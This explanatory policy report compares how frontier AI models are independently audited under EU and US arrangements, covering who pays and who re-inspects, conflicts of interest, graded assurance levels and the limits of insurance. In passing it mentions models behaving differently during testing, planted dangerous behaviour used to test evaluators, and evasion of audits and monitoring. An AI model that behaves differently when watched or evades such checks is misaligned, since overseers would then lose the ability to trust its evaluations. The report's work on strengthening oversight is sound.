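Companies can sign the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. They may skip independent testing if a model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk.

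The exception for a failed search is understandable, but a developer has some influence over whether its search fails, since it could offer a low fee or an impossibly short schedule. The code requires signatories to send the AI Office a report on each of these models, along with any available reports from external evaluators or a justification for not using one. The Office can therefore compare justifications across companies, and would notice if one company never found an evaluator when its competitors did.

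Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

The strongest part of the European system is the AI Office's power to evaluate a model itself, using its own staff or independent experts it appoints. It can do this to check compliance when a company's documents are not enough, or to investigate a serious risk. The experts may come from its scientific panel, which can also alert the Office to a dangerous model.

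The European regulator can thus choose an assessor the developer did not want and re-inspect work done by the developer's own evaluators. It has no duty to re-inspect a random sample of models, so whether evaluators expect anyone to check their work will depend on how often the regulator re-inspects it.

### Who chooses, pays, publishes and re-inspects

The table covers the arrangements as they stood in early December 2026, including rules that have not yet taken effect.

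| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who publishes | Who re-inspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Developer, with redactions | Nobody has to |
| California SB 813, independent verification organizations | Developer, among designated organisations, if it wants one | Usually the developer, at market rates | Nobody has to publish results | Nobody has to; agency can remove an organisation |
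| California AB 1405, registered auditors, from 2029 | Audited company | Usually the audited company | Nobody has to; report goes to the company | Nobody has to; agency may investigate complaints |
| White House accord | Developer | Presumably the developer | Undefined | Undefined |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | Probably METR's donors, given its past practice | METR, with narrow redactions | No public body has the task |
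| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI, by agreement with each assessor | Unclear | Assessors, with redactions and possible delays | No public body has the task |
| EU code of practice | Developer | Usually the developer | Developer sends reports to the AI Office | AI Office may, or may appoint experts |

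## Whether private inspection can work for AI evaluation

A law can require frontier developers to hire auditors, but the auditors must also be able to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Private inspection has tended to work best when inspectors measure something against an agreed standard and it stays the same after they leave. It must also be possible to identify bad inspectors when things they approved fail, and there must be enough good inspectors to replace them.

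Some parts of AI evaluation meet these conditions much better than others. Private firms can already check a developer's ordinary computer security and whether it followed its published safety plan. But there is no agreed method for deciding whether the risk of a catastrophe is low enough, so a regulator that delegated that judgement to a private firm would struggle to tell whether the firm had judged well.

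### An agreed standard

Boiler inspectors can look up how thick the steel has to be, but auditors of frontier AI have no such number. They also lack universally accepted criteria that are detailed enough to apply, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The paper's authors had little reason to exaggerate this gap, since several of the 48 work for organisations that evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain work if governments required more audits.

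In 2025 NIST proposed an outline for a general standard on testing AI but planned to leave out specific methods because they were changing too quickly. This was reasonable, since a standards committee can take years to revise a document, but two auditors could follow such a standard and still test the same model differently. Nine countries and the EU are working on common methods through a network of government evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) still describes shared ways of understanding AI systems as something the members need.

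### A property that someone can measure

An evaluator can count how many of 100 hacking tasks a model completes, but interpreting the count is harder. If the model completes a dangerous task, it clearly has the ability, but if it fails, the evaluator may not have tried hard enough. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an auditor who tests a model for three weeks and reports finding no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They warn that such a short audit would miss abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that models may also behave differently during testing.

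A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to answer them. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Testing on unseen data should make scores more trustworthy, but it cannot show how much real harm a model with a given score could do.

Secret tests are also harder for outsiders to check. The AI Security Institute summarises a proposal by its Canadian counterpart that evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold details that could help someone misuse a model or let a developer train on the test. Anyone repeating an evaluation to check it would need those details, so a regulator should have a legal right to see them.

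### A product that changes after the check

Developers often change an AI system after an evaluation. They may let the model use a new tool, relax a filter on dangerous requests, or send some users to a different model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift, and report that developers often make these changes without giving outside evaluators a chance to reassess the risk. If a developer made one change a week and one in twenty affected safety, the average evaluation would be out of date after about 20 weeks.

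Voting machine manufacturers need approval even to use a new glue, but the same rule would delay urgent fixes to an AI system. Brundage and colleagues instead propose that each audit list the conditions under which its conclusions hold, such as the model version and safety settings. Automatic monitoring would warn the auditor when one of these conditions changed. However, auditors have not agreed on which changes should require a new assessment.

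An auditor can also examine the wrong system. A developer may have several public models and others that only its employees use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before release could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it wants evaluators to work inside companies and does such work itself. But the argument is sound, because a test of the finished model cannot prevent harm that an earlier version has already done.

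A company's procedures change more slowly than its models. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing procedures once or twice a year, reviewing major decisions when they happen, and monitoring fast-changing behaviour continuously. An annual audit is therefore much better suited to checking how a company makes decisions than how its latest model behaves.

### Failures that expose bad evaluators

Ruptured breast implants eventually led French officials to the unapproved gel, but a bad evaluation of catastrophic risk may have no visible result for years. Suppose that one false pass in a hundred leads to a disaster. If an evaluator gave ten false passes, there would be about a 90% chance that none of them led to a disaster, and the evaluator might have an excellent reputation.

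A 2025 proposal in Tech Policy Press compares general-purpose AI with steam boilers and recommends creating trusted outside assessors, like Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, before the first disaster. Acting early makes sense, but it means AI evaluators will have to learn from smaller failures than the frequent explosions that taught boiler inspectors. If an evaluator reports that a model's safeguards are strong and outsiders break them within a week, the regulator should record the mistake and ask how it happened.

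A regulator could also test the evaluators directly. It could have two of them assess the same model separately and compare the results, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. It could also give evaluators a model deliberately trained to behave dangerously in rare circumstances, and see who notices. The advantage of the second test is that the regulator knows the right answer, whereas in the first, two evaluators may agree because they both missed the same thing.

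### Enough qualified evaluators

Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on frontier AI safety evaluation at nonprofits and government institutes around the end of 2025. METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo had 15 to 20. These organisations may have grown since, but governments and companies also want much more from them.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. That seems too strict, since a boiler inspector can find corrosion without knowing how to run a steelworks. But the team still needs someone who understands each part of the system it reviews.

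Finding qualified auditors is probably harder than paying for them. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a fairly thorough audit lasting several months would cost $1 million or more, which a large developer could easily afford. They suggest training academics as auditors and letting a lead firm hire specialists. For example, an accounting firm could examine the records while biologists and security researchers tested the model. Both suggestions would help, but the lead firm would still have to understand the specialists' work well enough to notice a gap between their reports.

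### What changes when there are only a few developers

New York State has thousands of stations that test cars, so a regulator can learn a lot by re-inspecting a random sample. But only six companies signed the White House accord. A regulator that rechecked one audit in five would reach about one company a year, and a mistaken pass for any of the others could be disastrous. Even if it rechecked all six audits and found no mistakes, it could be 95% confident only that the auditors' long-run error rate was below about 39%.

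Random sampling is still useful inside a company. An auditor can choose some of the developer's own tests at random and repeat them, or pick release decisions and ask for the records behind each one. A regulator can use the same method to check the auditor's work.

A small market also makes auditors dependent on their clients. According to Brundage and colleagues, a client in other industries typically threatens an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's yearly fees. An auditor that worked for all six companies and no one else, and charged them equally, would receive 16.7% of its fees from each, which exceeds both limits.

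Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could earn more from clients outside frontier AI. A higher limit would permit auditors' dependence on their clients without reducing it. Paying auditors from a central fund, as in the Gujarat experiment, would reduce it. Brundage and colleagues want progress towards such alternatives by the end of 2026, but do not recommend a particular one because they found little evidence on how well each works.

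The small number of developers also helps a regulator with few staff, because it can check every company. A team of twelve could spend two months a year at each of the six companies. It could not test every model in that time, but it could read every audit, question every auditor and repeat the most important tests.

### Shares, jobs and the AEF-1 standard

Many people who know how to evaluate frontier models used to work for the companies that make them, and some still own shares. An auditor with $2 million of a developer's shares would lose $200,000 if a critical report reduced their value by 10%. Brundage and colleagues would forbid lead auditors to own shares directly in a company they audit, but would let other team members own shares if they disclosed them, because a complete ban might exclude too many experts. Former employees may also find it hard to sell shares quickly while a company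 is private.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that the AI Evaluator Forum had twelve member organisations by November. The forum has written AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. It forbids developers from controlling evaluators or tying payment to the result, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, and protects their freedom to choose their methods. These are useful minimum rules for a field in which developers and evaluators have mostly negotiated private contracts.

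Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps, including one in the AEF-1 checklist's employment question. The question asks whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left or are negotiating a job. One person who worked on a recent METR assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet the correct answer was still "No". Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures, so METR apparently told readers more than the question required, but a less scrupulous evaluator could have left out the job talks.

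AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose competitors' stakes in them, but it does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire became one of OpenAI's assessors in 2026. Nobody has shown that Anthropic controls Goodfire or influences its work. But an evaluator partly owned by a rival of the company it assesses might have an incentive to be too harsh, and that incentive is unusual among private inspectors.

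The forum could copy simple rules from older professions. The journal *PNAS*, for example, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. The forum could ask evaluators about competing interests over the same period, and about job offers, without excluding anyone from this small field.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded much work on AI risk. Donors who fear AI could encourage evaluators to exaggerate its dangers, while fees and shares could give them a reason to play the dangers down. These pressures may not cancel out, so a regulator should ask evaluators to disclose their donors as well as their fees and shares.

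Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor, told Krywko that embedding auditors inside a company was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because they would come to see the staff as colleagues. Chiodo shares this concern but thinks auditors need to talk to staff and cannot rely on documents alone. Rotating auditors between companies might preserve most of their access to staff while making them less likely to become friends.

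Developers also control how much access evaluators get. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI may expand the programme later, but evaluators cannot force it to.

### Political pressure on public evaluators

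A government evaluator does not depend on developers for business, but it may need politicians' approval. In October, Reuters relayed a report that the Trump administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to the heads of its science and cybersecurity offices. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

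Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the government had recently asked CAISSI officials to answer informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics feared the White House might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Supporters thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

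Neither news report shows that anyone changed a finding. But CAISSI lacks a permanent director and has stopped publishing its assessments of how safely models perform, so outsiders would have trouble noticing if political pressure did affect its work. Members of Congress began asking in August why it had stopped publishing. A legal duty to publish findings, apart from dangerous details, would protect a public evaluator better than its position within government would.

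### Private audits with graded assurance

Brundage and colleagues want private organisations to do most audits of frontier AI under public supervision. They propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Ability to query the model; some internal information | Deliberate concealment; practices that differ from the documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
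| 2 | Months | Some of the model's inner workings; decision records; staff interviews | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | All models, records and relevant staff | Tampered monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice | New evasion techniques | Several million dollars a year |

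The authors recommend at least level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 in the near term for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought level 1 was already achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. Levels 3 and 4 would need new technology as well as money.

The levels would prevent a common misunderstanding, in which a reader who sees "passed an independent audit" may assume that the auditor searched for hidden models when it spent three weeks querying a public one. But a level describes only how thoroughly the auditor looked, so a high level doesn't mean that the developer is safe.

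Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" to keep auditors honest, a nonprofit that could inspect audits and revoke accreditation under government-approved standards. It could pay more than a government agency, which would help it hire. But it would compete with auditors and developers for the same few experts, so a small country might do better to share such a body with other countries.

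### Public evaluators for the most dangerous risks

*Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 conference paper by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compared nine audit systems, including those for aircraft, radio equipment, financial accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Governments were more directly involved when risks were severe or uncertain, checks were difficult, and auditors needed sensitive information. Private auditors did more when there were many products to check and the potential harm was smaller.

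Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to take part directly in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could audit governance and security and run simpler tests under public supervision. They note that only a few companies make advanced models, which makes direct public evaluation more practical than it would be for radio equipment.

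Stein and colleagues describe who does the work in each industry but do not measure how well the systems perform. The pattern might exist because governments chose wisely, or because a famous accident gave one agency a large budget. They assume that matching auditors well to risks makes a system effective, which is plausible but unproven.

They estimate that a large jurisdiction like the US or EU might need hundreds of public employees, including up to a dozen to investigate a single threat. If each investigation took a dozen people three months, checking one model at each of six companies for three threats would take the equivalent of 54 people working all year. Checking four models per company would take 216, about three times as many people as the AI Office had in its two main enforcement units.

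Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists, which is the main disagreement between the two proposals. Britain's institute shows that a government can build a strong team if it pays well and acts early. CAISI's small budget and changes of leadership suggest that many governments will not. A regulator without such a team could still place a few of its staff with private evaluators, where they would see the most sensitive tests and learn how to judge them.

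### The argument that audits are premature

The Business Software Alliance (2026), or BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed SB 813 shortly before it became law. It argued that California should decide which uses of AI need outside checks, and what auditors should look for, before designating any auditors. It also objected that the bill did not require auditors to have minimum experience or to show that their methods had been validated.

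BSA was right that a government designation can make a weak auditor look credible, as it did for several bad toy laboratories. BSA would prefer California to follow international standards, and notes that one international committee has already published more than 20 on AI. But BSA does not identify a standard that an auditor could use to decide when a model is too dangerous to release.

For high-risk uses, BSA recommends that companies run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their own systems. Both are useful, but they leave a regulator relying on what the company says about itself. Waiting to start audits also slows learning, since evaluators and standards committees learn partly by doing them. Federal certification of voting machines did not require testers to try to break in until fifteen years after California's review of the machines.

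The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) is more favourable to outside assessment. The forum, an industry body for frontier developers, thinks outside assessors can confirm safety claims and add expertise "where appropriate". That phrase leaves the choice with developers, who may be least willing to invite them when they expect bad news.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The nonprofit says New York City's hiring law was too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. A regulator should therefore decide the scope of an audit itself, include harms that a developer's own plan leaves out, and make sure that paying for an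 audit does not excuse the developer from liability.

### Whether insurers could inspect AI

A boiler insurer has a reason to inspect carefully because it pays for the damage if the boiler explodes. Insurers could have the same reason to check AI, but many have not decided whether they want to cover it. Brundage and colleagues report that some have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies while others sell special cover for it. Exclusions often need government approval, so Brundage and colleagues want officials to decide pending requests quickly. Companies would then know which risks they still had to insure.

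The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) is trying to connect insurance with inspection through a certification called AIUC-1. It involves technical tests of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and evaluators repeat the tests every quarter. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a new service that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a common examination of a company's security controls. AIUC offers the service jointly with the American accountants' association AICPA. Desai's company sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the market's growth.

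This arrangement could work well for a shop that uses an AI agent to answer customers. The agent might promise wrong refunds or reveal private data, and these losses would probably be small and frequent enough for insurers to learn which faults cause them. Quarterly tests also suit a changing product better than a yearly inspection. But a firm that tests agents does not necessarily pay when they fail. The boiler insurer's incentive to inspect carefully exists here only if the insurer inspects the agents itself or checks the certifier's work.

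Insurance is less suitable for catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer has a $1 billion policy, a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and an audit would reduce its chance by one in 10,000. The audit would be worth $10 million to the public but only $100,000 to the insurer. If the audit cost $1 million, an insurer concerned only with claims would not buy it. The insurer would also have no past catastrophes to base a premium on. In addition, a fault in one popular model could produce thousands of claims at once.

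Brundage and colleagues likewise think insurance is best suited to the everyday risks of using AI, not to the uncertain risks of developing frontier models. But they think insurers could help pay auditors, since an insurer wants an accurate report more than a flattering one. Two of the paper's authors work for AIUC, and one of them also sits on METR's board, which is another sign of how small this field is.

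### What a regulator could delegate now

The case for delegation depends on the task. The table gives a rough judgement for four tasks that a regulator might delegate to a private evaluator.

| Task | What the evaluator checks against | Can someone else repeat the check? | Delegate now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computer security | Established security standards | Yes | Yes |
| Following a published safety plan | The developer's own promises | Mostly, from records and interviews | Yes, if the regulator also reviews the plan |
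| Testing for dangerous abilities | Methods that differ among evaluators | Yes, with the same access and methods | Partly; the regulator should repeat key tests |
| Judging whether catastrophic risk is acceptable | No agreed limit | There is no agreed answer to compare | No |

Security firms have long tested passwords, access rights and company networks, and some leading AI developers already hire them. These firms have much less experience protecting the files that contain a trained model, which a thief could copy and run without the developer's safeguards. A regulator could delegate the ordinary checks immediately and add specialists to check how model files are protected.

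Inspectors can also check fairly easily, from records and interviews, whether a company follows its safety plan. Brundage and colleagues warn that companies often make vague claims about their safeguards, so the regulator should first require them to rewrite promises that nobody could verify. The regulator must also judge the plan itself.

Tests for dangerous abilities can produce useful evidence even without an agreed standard, especially when they detect one of those abilities. A report that none were detected deserves more suspicion, so the regulator should have its own staff or another evaluator repeat the most important tests.

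Private evaluators can collect evidence about catastrophic risk too, but officials should decide what it means. Two careful experts could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster is acceptable. The answer depends partly on how much danger the public should bear, and an evaluator whom the developer chose and paid has no special authority to decide that.
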